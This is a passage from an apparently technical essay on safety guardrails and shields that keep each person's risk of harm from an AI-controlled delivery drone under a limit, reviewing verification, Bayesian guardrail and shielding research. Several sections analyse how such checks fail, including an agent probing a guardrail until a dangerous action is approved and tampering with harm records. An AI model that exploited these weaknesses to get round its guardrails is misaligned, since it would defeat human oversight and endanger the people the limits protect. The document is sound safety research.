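The reward r(s, a) measures how useful an action is for the delivery. start(s) is 1 if the flight begins in state s and 0 otherwise, and t(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Line 1 therefore requires the drone to leave each state as often as it arrives there. c_Anna(s, a) is the expected number of injuries to Anna when the drone takes action a in state s. The solution gives a policy in which the drone takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total of x over all actions in that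 state. This works as long as every flight eventually ends.

At the fork where each branch gives the person below it a risk of 1.6 in a million, lines 2 and 3 become 1.6 × x_Anna ≤ 1 and 1.6 × x_Ben ≤ 1, where x_Anna and x_Ben are the probabilities of taking the branch over each house. The two probabilities add up to 1, so each must be between 37.5% and 62.5%, which a fair coin satisfies. If the branch over Anna's house is faster, the program sets x_Anna to 62.5%.

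Each additional resident adds one limit to the linear program. With 1,000 states, five actions and 100,000 residents, the program has 5,000 unknowns, 1,000 equations and 100,000 limits. Solving it would probably take more than half a second, but the software could do it before the flight. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the computation time no longer grows exponentially with the number of residents.

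The bound is exact if the drone can injure each person at most once per flight, for example because any accident ends the flight. It is also close when injuries are rare and independent. A thousand flights that each have a one-in-a-million risk of injuring Anna give her 0.001 expected injuries and a 0.0009995 probability of injury. The bound is loose when one accident tends to lead to more. If one flight in two million injures Anna three times, her probability of injury is 0.5 in a million but her expected number of injuries is 1.5 in a million, so the software rejects the route.

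The exact rule lets a policy spare Ben by directing the remaining risk to Anna once the drone has injured her. The upper bound also prevents this, because it counts every injury.

### Merged states and uncertain probabilities

The linear program requires a list of states, and a model with 40 yes-or-no facts has over a trillion. The software can shorten the list by merging states. If it keeps track of only ten of the facts, 1,024 merged states remain, each covering about a billion of the original ones. The chance of a motor failure may differ among those billion states, so the merged model gives a range instead of a single probability. The software then assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges at every step:

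bₖ₊₁(s) = the highest possible value of the sum, over all next states s′, of t(s, s′) × bₖ(s′)

Here bₖ(s) is a bound on the probability that Anna comes to harm within k steps. It replaces the exact probability hₖ(s) in the earlier recursion. To find the highest value, the software gives each next state its minimum probability, then assigns what is left to the most dangerous states first:

| What happens next | Permitted probability | Anna's risk afterwards | Worst case |
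|---|---|---|---|
| The drone loses control | 0.1% to 0.3% | 100 in a million | 0.3% |
| It makes an emergency landing | 1% to 2% | 10 in a million | 2% |
| It flies on normally | 97% to 99% | 0 | 97.7% |

The bound on Anna's risk is 0.3% of 100 plus 2% of 10, or 0.5 in a million.

A model with such ranges is an interval MDP, a type of robust MDP, which allows a set of possible probabilities for each transition. The ranges can also express uncertainty about the world. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn the ranges from data. They try each action many times in a simulator, count how often each next state follows, and calculate a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. They divide the permitted chance of error among all the transitions, so that all the ranges are correct at once with a probability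 of at least 95%. A shield then allows only behavior that meets the safety limit for every combination of probabilities within the ranges.

They tested this on two versions each of three tasks (media streaming, a grid world and the game Pac-Man), using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. Their shields met the required level of safety. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often failed to meet it with small or moderate samples, though it often earned high rewards. In one version of Pac-Man, too few samples made the ranges so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the experiments could not have detected rare failures, and the support for the method comes mainly from the proof.

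Learning very small probabilities this way takes a lot of data. Suppose the drone's model has 1,000 transitions, and one of them, straight from normal flight to an injury, never occurs in 20,000 samples. With 95% confidence for the whole model, the upper bound on that transition's probability is still about 530 in a million, hundreds of times the limit. But if an injury requires a motor failure followed by a parachute failure, and neither occurs in 20,000 tests of its own, the bound on the probability of injury is the product of the two bounds, or about 0.28 in a million. Multiplying the bounds depends on the state containing everything that affects the second failure, so it is wrong if, for example, cold weather causes both failures and the model leaves out temperature.

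The number of samples needed also depends on the formula for the ranges. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds an interval MDP from a fixed set of past data. For simplicity, it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) for n samples and a permitted error δ per transition. In the drone example, this margin is 1.6%, about 30 times the 530 in a million above. Reducing it to one in a million would take about five trillion samples, compared with about 11 million using the formula of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter ranges may be possible. Their largest test, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, used a risk threshold of 1%, 10,000 times the drone's limit.

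No amount of sampling can show that a transition is impossible. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the possible transitions are already known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the same assumption in some experiments, and in others they assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. The second assumption is reasonable in a game, but for the drone it could rule out the rare accidents that the limit concerns, unless the minimum is extremely small.

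### Bounds on neural networks

The drone might use a neural network to steer or to predict where people will be. The network's inputs, such as camera images, have too many possible values to list, so a neural network verifier tries to prove that the output stays within certain bounds for every input in a region. For example, it might prove that the drone keeps 50 meters away from Anna's house for all wind readings up to 12 meters per second. Anna's risk is then at most the probability of a reading outside the region plus the highest risk that remains when the drone keeps its distance.

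Each layer of a typical network calculates weighted sums of its inputs and then replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. Consider a tiny network with weights from an example by Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are both between −1 and 1, and the network calculates:

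y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂)

The simplest method computes the range of each layer's values from the range of the layer before. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives at most 2, and z is at most 4. But y₁ and y₂ can't both be 2, because y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The true maximum of z is 2.

A method called CROWN keeps track of how the layers depend on the original inputs. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. If y lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then:

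ReLU(y) ≤ u × (y − l) / (u − l)

Here the line is (y + 2)/2, so z is at most (y₁ + y₂ + 4)/2. Since y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, this equals x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The bound of 3 is closer to the true maximum than 4 is, but still too high.

A verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the problem into cases. Whether y₁ and y₂ are positive or negative gives four cases, and z is at most 2 in each. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, although verifiers can often rule out many of them together. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network can exceed a bound is NP-complete, but a verifier that stops early still has a valid, looser bound. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of smaller input regions at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

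An annual competition tests the limits of such tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the 2025 edition, which had eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,982 and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. It settled all 186 problems for a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 parameters each. For image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, it settled 160 of 200 problems, after the organizers of that set had removed the easiest cases. It settled 38 of the 60 problems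 in a set chosen to be difficult.

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, though some of its problems involve changing only one pixel. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests α,β-CROWN on image networks with 14 to 32 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates bounds on the next word for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, in about 18 seconds per input. Each bound covers only a limited neighborhood of one input. Large language models today can have hundreds of billions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-2.

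Memory is one obstacle to larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 outputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They divided the work between two GPUs. One method halved peak memory but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Another reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% and left the bounds unchanged.

Time is also a constraint. Many of the competition's problems allow about 100 seconds for verification, but the drone has only about half a second to choose a route. A developer would therefore verify the network before the flight for all the conditions the drone might meet. During the flight, the drone would only need to check that the current conditions are among them.

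A verifier can also contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid example of a violation. α,β-CROWN did so once and another tool 94 times. The runner-up, vibecheck, had no such errors. Two researchers built it in about two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs, which a separate, simpler program could then check.

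### Proofs about a model

Critics of formal verification in AI safety object that a proof covers a mathematical model, not the physical world. A proof about the steering network does not show that the motors will respond, that the wind sensor works or that Anna is at home. For pandemics or political manipulation, nobody has a model accurate enough to support a precise proof about who would be harmed.

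A proof makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can test them separately. For example, they can drop the drone from a crane and widen the ranges in the model if it drifts farther than they expected. The calculation can also include the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose the bound on Anna's risk is 0.5 in a million if the model is right, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is wrong. Her overall risk is still below one in a million if her risk under a wrong model is at most about 500 in a million.

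This reply is convincing for drones, because engineers can test the parts and a falling drone can do only limited damage. It is much weaker for an AI system that acts across society, because a wrong model might omit a danger to almost everyone. For such a system, the estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong matters more than the proof.

### The most alarming plausible theory

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose addresses this uncertainty by weighing many theories of the world. Suppose five theories start with equal prior weights. Bayes' rule then raises the weights of those that predict the data well and lowers the others, with this result for a route over Anna's house:

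| Theory | Current weight | Anna's risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2 in a million |
| B | 25% | 0.3 in a million |
| C | 10% | 0.8 in a million |
| D | 4% | 5 in a million |
| E | 1% | 0.1 in a million |

The weighted average is about 0.48 in a million, so a guardrail based on the average would allow the route. But if theory D is true, Anna's risk is five times the limit.

Bengio and colleagues prove two bounds that avoid this problem. One assumes that the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the risk it predicts, and uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product as the bound. Here that theory is D, so the bound is 5 in a million. They prove that, with enough data, a bound chosen this way is at least the true risk. But the theorem does not give the amount of data needed, so a developer can't tell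 when the guarantee starts to apply.

The other bound allows the observations to depend on one another and on the system's own actions. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. In symbols, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action:

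P(H = 1 | true theory, data, action) ≤ the maximum, over the theories kept, of P(H = 1 | theory, data, action)

Misleading data can lower the true theory's weight, but the probability that the weight ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it stays above α, so the guardrail never drops the true theory, and the maximum is at least as high as the risk that theory predicts.

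In the example, setting α to 0.05 keeps A, B and C and gives a bound of 0.8 in a million, so the guardrail approves the route. But each theory had a prior weight of 20%, so the confidence is just under 75%. For 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.002. The guardrail then keeps all five theories, including D, and rejects the route.

This bound suits a per-person limit well because, if each theory predicts a risk for every resident, keeping the true theory makes the bound valid for all of them at once. The confidence does not fall as the population grows or flights are repeated, but the amount of computation does grow. If the leading theory has a weight of 10% and α is 0.002, the guardrail may have to keep up to 1,151 theories. Checking one route for 100,000 residents could then require calculating 115 million probabilities.

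Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game. In each round, an agent chooses among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. An option's average reward depends on which of its features match a hidden list, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, theories about that list. If the reward in any round exceeds a threshold, an explosion kills the agent. Seeking reward therefore conflicts with safety, as seeking profit can for a company. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds for each setting.

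With α close to 0, the guardrail based on the second bound rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average. The theorem covers only very cautious settings, because it gives no guarantee once α exceeds the true theory's prior weight, which is 1/1,024 in this game. In a separate test of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger when α was large.

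Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action, since an agent that took 25 actions at that limit would die about 93% of the time. The guardrail did much better with lower limits.

### What the harm bound depends on

Both proofs require the true theory to be on the list. An unsigned note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that this makes the guarantee circular, because a developer would already have to solve much of the safety problem to know that the list contains a correct model of the world. It adds that the theorem doesn't provide even a weaker guarantee if the list contains only approximately correct theories.

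The charge of circularity is partly right. Showing that a long list contains the truth is easier than showing that one particular model is true, and in the simulated game it was trivial. If the only unknown about the drone is its motor failure rate, a list of closely spaced rates might be good enough in practice. But lengthening the list shrinks each theory's share of the prior weight. With a million equally weighted theories and 99% confidence, α must be below one in a hundred million, so the guardrail keeps theories with almost no support and rejects many safe actions.

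Bengio and colleagues write that if the true theory is not among those considered and the data are independent, the weight moves toward the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth overall. This gives little assurance that a per-person limit is met, because a theory could predict a million ordinary flights very well and leave out the one failure that sends the drone into Anna's house.

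Computing the weights is also difficult. For realistic theories, the software can't apply Bayes' rule exactly, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights and search for alarming theories. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates can get closer to the true weights as computing power increases, which could make the guardrail safer. This is an advantage, but a developer still can't tell from it how large the error is today.

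An unfinished search is also more dangerous here than in neural network verification. A verifier that stops early overestimates the bound, which leads to false refusals, whereas a guardrail that stops before it finds theory D underestimates the bound and approves the route. Bengio and colleagues note that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the weights. They also list excessive caution and errors in the learned estimates as open problems.

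Records of harm can also be wrong. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. While the records are accurate, no amount of data can distinguish the two. During that time, a guardrail with a small enough α very probably keeps both theories. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

The note places the guardrail within Scientist AI, a broader 2025 proposal by Bengio and others for an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The note's objection is that a developer could still build a goal-seeking agent around the predictor, and no theorem about the predictor's training can prevent this.

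If such an agent proposes actions to the guardrail, it may find cases where the guardrail's estimates are wrong. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly approves one dangerous action in 1,000. If the agent proposes 1,000 different dangerous actions and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is approved.

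## Blocking actions before they are taken

A shield does most of its risk calculation in advance. Before the flight, the software works out which actions are acceptable in each state of the world model. During the flight, it only has to identify the current state, look up the acceptable actions and block any others, which suits a drone that has half a second to decide. The system proposing actions can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the shield checks only the proposed action. But shields give their strongest guarantees when the permitted risk is zero. A limit above zero, or a separate limit for each person, weakens those guarantees or makes them harder to obtain.

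### Shields that allow no risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Such a system has to try actions before it has learned their effects, so it can cause harm during learning.

The shield needs a rule about what must never happen and a rough model of the surroundings. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, which often makes it much smaller than a full world model, but it must include everything the surroundings might do. The shield treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game and allows an action only if the system can stay safe afterwards whatever the opponent does. For example, a car heading for a cliff needs distance to brake, so the shield must start blocking acceleration well before the car reaches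 the edge.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute the acceptable actions by working backwards. The software starts with the set of states in which harm has occurred. It adds every state from which the surroundings can force the system into the set, whatever the system does, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The states outside the set are safe, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead from one safe state to another. The computation time is proportional to the size of the model, and some shields handle models with billions of states.

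The shield can give the system a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the system choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. In both cases it allows every policy that carries no risk of harm in the model, and only those policies, so it is sound and has no false refusals. As with exact checks, protecting many people adds no special difficulty when each person's risk limit is zero.

Unfortunately, a shield of this kind would never let the drone take off, because motors occasionally fail.

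### A separate limit at every step

The obvious remedy is to allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a software library that computes the risk of every action in every state, which is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The library stores these risks before the system starts. At decision time, it converts the sensor readings into a state of the model, looks up the risk of the proposed action and compares it with a threshold.

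If the risk is too high, the library can substitute a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the acceptable action that the system rates highest. If no action is acceptable, the library allows the least risky ones, even though they exceed the threshold.

In an example by Pranger and Könighofer, the threshold is 5% and the shield looks 15 steps ahead. The total risk over those 15 steps can still exceed 5%, because the shield calculates each action's risk as if the system will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the system can take another 5% risk at the next step. If it takes a 5% risk at each of the 15 steps, the probability of harm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

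Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In their example, the limit is 10% over four steps, and a system meets it by taking a certain risky action no more than once. They consider three designs:

- The shield allows the risky action whenever the system could still meet the limit by behaving safely from then on. It then allows the action at every step, and the total risk can exceed the limit.
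- The shield blocks the risky action if the system has already taken it. This respects the limit, but such shields tend to be cautious and hard to compute.
- The shield never allows the risky action. In other models, this can leave the system with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

They choose the first design. This choice is reasonable if the aim is to stop a system from making its situation hopeless, but the design does not enforce the limit as written.

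A common heuristic, called a δ-shield, compares the minimum risk before and after an action. With δ set to 0.5, an action may at most double the minimum risk. Heck and colleagues show why this fails, using the earlier example in which a system makes two choices in a row. Each riskier option adds a 10% chance of immediate failure, and there is a further 10% risk at the end that the system can't avoid:

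| Choices | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Safer option both times | 10% |
| Riskier option once | 19% |
| Riskier option both times | 27.1% |

If the limit is 20%, the system may take the riskier option once. But at each step, the riskier option raises the minimum risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double, so the δ-shield allows it both times. A stricter δ would block it both times. No value of δ allows it exactly once, because the shield does not store earlier choices, and without them the two decisions are identical.

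### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

A shield with memory can solve this example, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not always enough. Their proof uses a model with five states: a start, a left side, a right side, a good ending and a bad ending. From the start, a coin flip sends the system left or right. On either side, the safe action leads to the good ending and the risky action leads to the bad one. The probability of the bad ending must not exceed 50%.

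A policy that takes the risky action only on the left or only on the right has a risk of 50%, which is within the limit. A policy that takes it on both sides has a risk of 100%.

Suppose the system has gone left and proposes the risky action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that is risky only on the left, which respects the limit. If the shield allows the action, it must block the risky action on the right to stop a policy that is risky on both sides. It then interferes with the policy that is risky only on the right, which also respects the limit. So no shield can both enforce the limit and allow every policy that respects it. The same result holds for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, given suitable probabilities in the model.

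Whether the system stays within the limit depends on everything it might have done, but a shield has access only to what the system actually did. If the system goes left at a fork, the shield has no way to determine what it would have done on the right. If the system submitted its whole policy in advance, the shield could check it, but that check can require a very large amount of computation when the world is described compactly.

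### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore has to make assumptions about the paths that the system did not take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the system would have acted as safely as possible on all of them. It keeps a running tally of the extra risk the system has taken:

risk tally = the sum, over all choices so far, of (probability of the path up to that choice) × (minimum risk after the choice − minimum risk before it)

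The shield allows a choice if it keeps the tally at or below the limit minus the minimum risk at the start. In the two-choice example, this difference is 20% − 10%, or 10 percentage points. Taking the riskier option at the first choice adds 9 points, so the shield allows it. Taking it again at the second would add 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 points, bringing the tally to 17.1, so the shield blocks it. The system's total risk is then 19%, which is within the limit.

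Their pessimistic shield assumes that the system would have acted as dangerously as possible on the other paths. Its tally measures how much safer the system has been than that:

safety tally = the sum, over all choices so far, of (probability of the path up to that choice) × (maximum risk before the choice − maximum risk after it)

The shield allows only the safest actions until the tally reaches the maximum risk at the start minus the limit, which here is 27.1% − 20%, or 7.1 percentage points. If the system proposes the riskier option first, the shield substitutes the safer one, because the riskier option would add nothing to the tally. The safer option adds 8.1 points, so the shield allows the riskier option at the second step. The total risk is again 19%.

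In the coin-flip model, each side has a probability of 50%, so a risky action on either side adds 50 points to the risk tally, which is exactly the optimistic shield's allowance. The optimistic shield allows the risky action on whichever side the system reaches, which makes the bad ending certain. The pessimistic shield blocks the risky action on both sides. This reduces the risk to zero but also blocks the two policies that respect the limit.

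In general, the optimistic shield allows every policy that respects the limit, but it does not enforce the limit. The pessimistic shield does enforce it, but causes many false refusals. Both need little computation at decision time because they only update a running total. If the limit is zero, both give the same result as the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues.

### Building a shield from experience

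A shield for the coin-flip model could also follow a rule, fixed in advance, that allows the risky action only on the left. It would then enforce the limit while still using the permitted risk. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that allowing any further policy would break the limit. They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but have no general algorithm for computing one directly.

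One method builds a shield gradually from a log of situations and the choices the system made in them. The shield at first allows only the safest actions. The software considers the logged choices one at a time and adds a choice to the shield if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order matters because adding a risky choice of little value early in the log can leave too little of the risk limit for a more valuable choice later.

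The online version does the same while the system is running. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the system proposes it, reevaluates it when the episode ends, and may allow it from the next episode on. For the drone, an episode would be one flight.

Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield at every step is unsafe, although it could let the shield allow an acceptable choice immediately. Suppose the system in the coin-flip model goes left and proposes the risky action. The shield has not yet allowed any risky action, so allowing this one brings the total risk to 50%, which is within the limit. But if the system had gone right, the shield would have allowed the risky action there for the same reason. The system therefore reaches the bad ending however the coin lands. Each version of the shield would enforce the limit if it were used throughout, but here the coin flip determines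 which version the system gets. Waiting until the end of the episode to update the shield avoids this, because the shield is then fixed before the coin flip.

### Tests of the new shields

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a power-management problem (797 states) and two drone delivery tasks (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each model they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that chose at random. They tested each agent with three limits per model, which gave 36 combinations.

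The largest difference was in the power-management problem. These are the results for the greedy agent with a limit of 1%:

| Shield | Probability of reaching a bad state | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% |
| Heuristic δ-shield | 47.9% | 100% |
| Zero-risk | 0% | 77.1% |
| Online | 1.0% | 79.0% |
| Built from a log | 1.0% | 79.2% |

The heuristic shield in the table is a variant of the δ-shield that allows a fixed increase over the minimum risk instead of a multiple of it. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. The original δ-shield blocked every risky choice because the minimum risk in these models was zero, and any risk above zero is more than double that minimum.

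The online shield's 1.0% is an estimate from at least 20,000 simulated episodes of 50 steps, repeated three times, while the other figures are exact calculations. The estimate could not confirm a limit of one in a million, so the case for the online shield rests mainly on the proof.

The freedom that the new shields give the system depends heavily on the limit. For the greedy agent in the larger drone model, the online shield allowed 73.3% of choices when the limit was 20%, compared with 16% for the zero-risk shield. When the limit was 1%, the online shield allowed only 16%, the same as the zero-risk shield. A parcel drone with a limit of one in a million might therefore have little more freedom than it would under a zero-risk shield, though this depends on how its risks are distributed. The heuristic shield sometimes did better than the online shield. For the random agent in the smaller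 drone model with a limit of 20%, the heuristic shield allowed 83.9% of choices while keeping the risk to 5.2%, and the online shield allowed 72.2%.

The shields handled roughly 700 to 3,000 queries per second on one processor core, including the time to run the simulation. Computing the minimum risks beforehand took less than a second. The online shield was slower for longer episodes. In the smaller drone model, its speed fell from 2,200 queries per second for 10-step episodes to 300 for 200-step episodes.

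Checking 50 routes in half a second requires 100 queries per second, so these speeds are enough for a single harm event. If each of the 100,000 residents had a separate shield, checking all the routes would require five million queries. At the measured speeds, this would take between 28 minutes and two hours on one core.

### When people's safest actions conflict

Besides the problem of speed, a shield that protects many people may have no suitable action to fall back on. When one of these shields blocks an action, it falls back on one that keeps the risk of the bad event as low as possible. Such an action always exists when there is one bad event and a finite set of actions, but the safest action for Anna may be the most dangerous for Ben, as at the earlier fork. Heck and colleagues study only a single bad event, so the conclusions here about many people are inferences from their definitions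 rather than results they prove.

Suppose the drone can follow the river, which gives Anna and Ben a risk of 0.5 in a million each. It can also take a shorter route that leads to a fork. One branch gives Anna a risk of 3 in a million and Ben none, and the other does the reverse. The drone's battery is too small for it to turn back at the fork. Anna and Ben each have a shield with a limit of one in a million, and each shield assumes that the drone will later do whatever is safest for that person:

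| Action | Anna's shield | Ben's shield |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the river | Allows it (0.5 in a million) | Allows it (0.5 in a million) |
| Take the shorter route | Allows it (0, using Ben's branch later) | Allows it (0, using Anna's branch later) |
| Fly over Anna's house | Blocks it (3 in a million) | Allows it (0) |
| Fly over Ben's house | Allows it (0) | Blocks it (3 in a million) |

Both shields allow the shorter route, but at the fork no action passes both shields. A fair coin flip would give Anna and Ben each a risk of 1.5 in a million, which exceeds both limits. The river route would have kept both risks within the limits.

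One way to avoid the conflict is to use a single shield that treats harm to anyone as the bad event. There is then always a least risky action, but the shield enforces an any-harm limit, so in a large town it would reject many routes that meet the per-person limit.

A better solution is to agree on one fallback policy for everyone before the flight. If the model is small enough to list its states, the linear program described earlier can find a policy that keeps every resident within the limit. Suppose that any accident ends the flight. Let Vᵢ(s) be person i's risk from state s if the drone follows the fallback policy, and let Qᵢ(s, a) be the risk if it first takes action a and then follows that policy. The shield keeps a tally for each person:

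Tᵢ = the sum, over all departures from the fallback policy so far, of Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s)

The shield allows an action only if Vᵢ(start) + Tᵢ, counting the new action, is at most p for every person. Otherwise, the drone follows the fallback policy, which leaves the tallies unchanged. A person's overall risk equals Vᵢ(start) plus the average final tally over all possible flights. Because the shield keeps Vᵢ(start) + Tᵢ at or below p on every flight, the overall risk is also at most p.

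In the example, the fallback policy follows the river and would flip a fair coin if the drone reached the fork. Under this policy, Anna and Ben each start with a risk of 0.5 in a million. Taking the shorter route would raise each risk to 1.5 in a million, so the shield blocks that route before take-off.

For 1,000 states, five actions and 100,000 residents, the software would have to store about 500 million values of Qᵢ, which takes about 2 gigabytes. Checking one action would take about 100,000 additions and comparisons, which a modern processor can do in about a millisecond or less. Finding the fallback policy takes the most computation, but the software can do that before the flight.

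This shield also blocks some policies that respect the limit, as the impossibility proof implies it must. Suppose a gust pushes the drone left on half of its flights, and a shortcut there would add 1.5 in a million to Anna's risk. If her risk is otherwise zero, a policy that takes this shortcut gives her an overall risk of 0.75 in a million, which is within the limit. But on the flights that go left, her tally would reach 1.5 in a million and exceed the limit, so the shield blocks the shortcut.

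Sometimes no policy keeps everyone within the limit. Koenighofer and colleagues note that it is formally impossible to compute a shield when no safe action exists, and suggest lowering the safety requirement if possible. This means choosing a higher threshold when there is a single bad event, but with many people, somebody also has to decide whose threshold to raise. If the fork were the drone's only option, the operator could accept a risk of 1.5 in a million each for Anna and Ben, or 3 in a million for one of them.

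### Several systems with a shield each

A town may also have several drones, each with its own shield, and whether one drone's action is safe can then depend on what the others do. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a line of cars. A car cannot prevent the car behind from running into it, so no shield can guarantee its safety without assumptions about the other cars. To solve this, they put the cars in an order and let each car's shield rely on the guarantees of the shields earlier in the order.

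*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. Without assumptions about the other system, each system's shield must block 1, so the systems can never choose the safe combination (1, 0), even if it earns the most reward. If the systems are drones and choosing 1 means flying down Anna's street, neither drone could ever use it, although one drone at a time would be safe.

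They solve this with contracts, which are sets of promises such as "the second drone stays out of the street". The software checks all the promises in a contract together before the systems start, so each promise can depend on the others. Each system then follows its own list of permitted actions without needing a central controller.

The tests used six simulated environments. In three of them, separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule. For example, two warehouse robots could reach a position in which one had to move out of the other's way, but no move was safe against everything the other might do, so its shield could leave it with no permitted action. With contracts, the systems could coordinate and still satisfy the rule. In the largest environments, the software examined up to 12,001 possible contracts and certified up to 390 as safe.

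These contracts guarantee absolute safety, and Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic limits to future work. A contract could therefore ensure that two drones are never above Anna's street at the same time, but not yet that her combined risk from all the drones in town stays below one in a million.

### Looking only a short way ahead

If the full model is too large to analyze, a shield can instead look just a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simple backup controller and a set of states in which that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The shield allows an action if the backup controller could then, with high probability, return the system to this set within a fixed number of steps without entering an unsafe state. For the drone, the set might consist of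 hovering positions above an empty field.

The probabilities of failure allowed at each step must add up to the overall limit. For a flight of 1,000 steps with a limit of one in a million, the allowed chance of failure could be one in a billion per step. Checking such a small probability would otherwise require huge samples. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by using a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty with a formula, so the guarantee depends on that model being well calibrated.

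The method also needs a backup controller and a safe set from the start. It rejects an action if the backup controller can't return to the safe set in time, even if a better controller could. Looking further ahead allows more actions but takes longer to compute. An automated system that buys antibiotics has no obvious equivalent of hovering above an empty field, since ceasing to buy could also harm patients. The limit applies to the probability of leaving the safe region, so if that region excludes harm to anyone, the method enforces an any-harm limit.

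Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do without a full model of the environment. They point out that accelerating towards a green light can look safe one step ahead but leave too little room to stop if the light changes. Their shield therefore evaluates whole routines, called options, such as driving to the next intersection. It learns from experience to estimate the probability that a routine will finish safely, and uses the estimate to adjust how often the system chooses it:

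new probability of a routine = old probability × estimated safety / the sum of these products over all routines

Suppose a system chooses routine A 90% of the time and routine B 10% of the time. A has a 50% chance of being safe, and B is always safe. The shield lowers the probability of choosing A to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%, so the system still has a 41% chance of causing harm. The shield rules out a routine completely only if the routine's estimated probability of being safe is zero. It cannot enforce a limit on risk because its formula contains no threshold.

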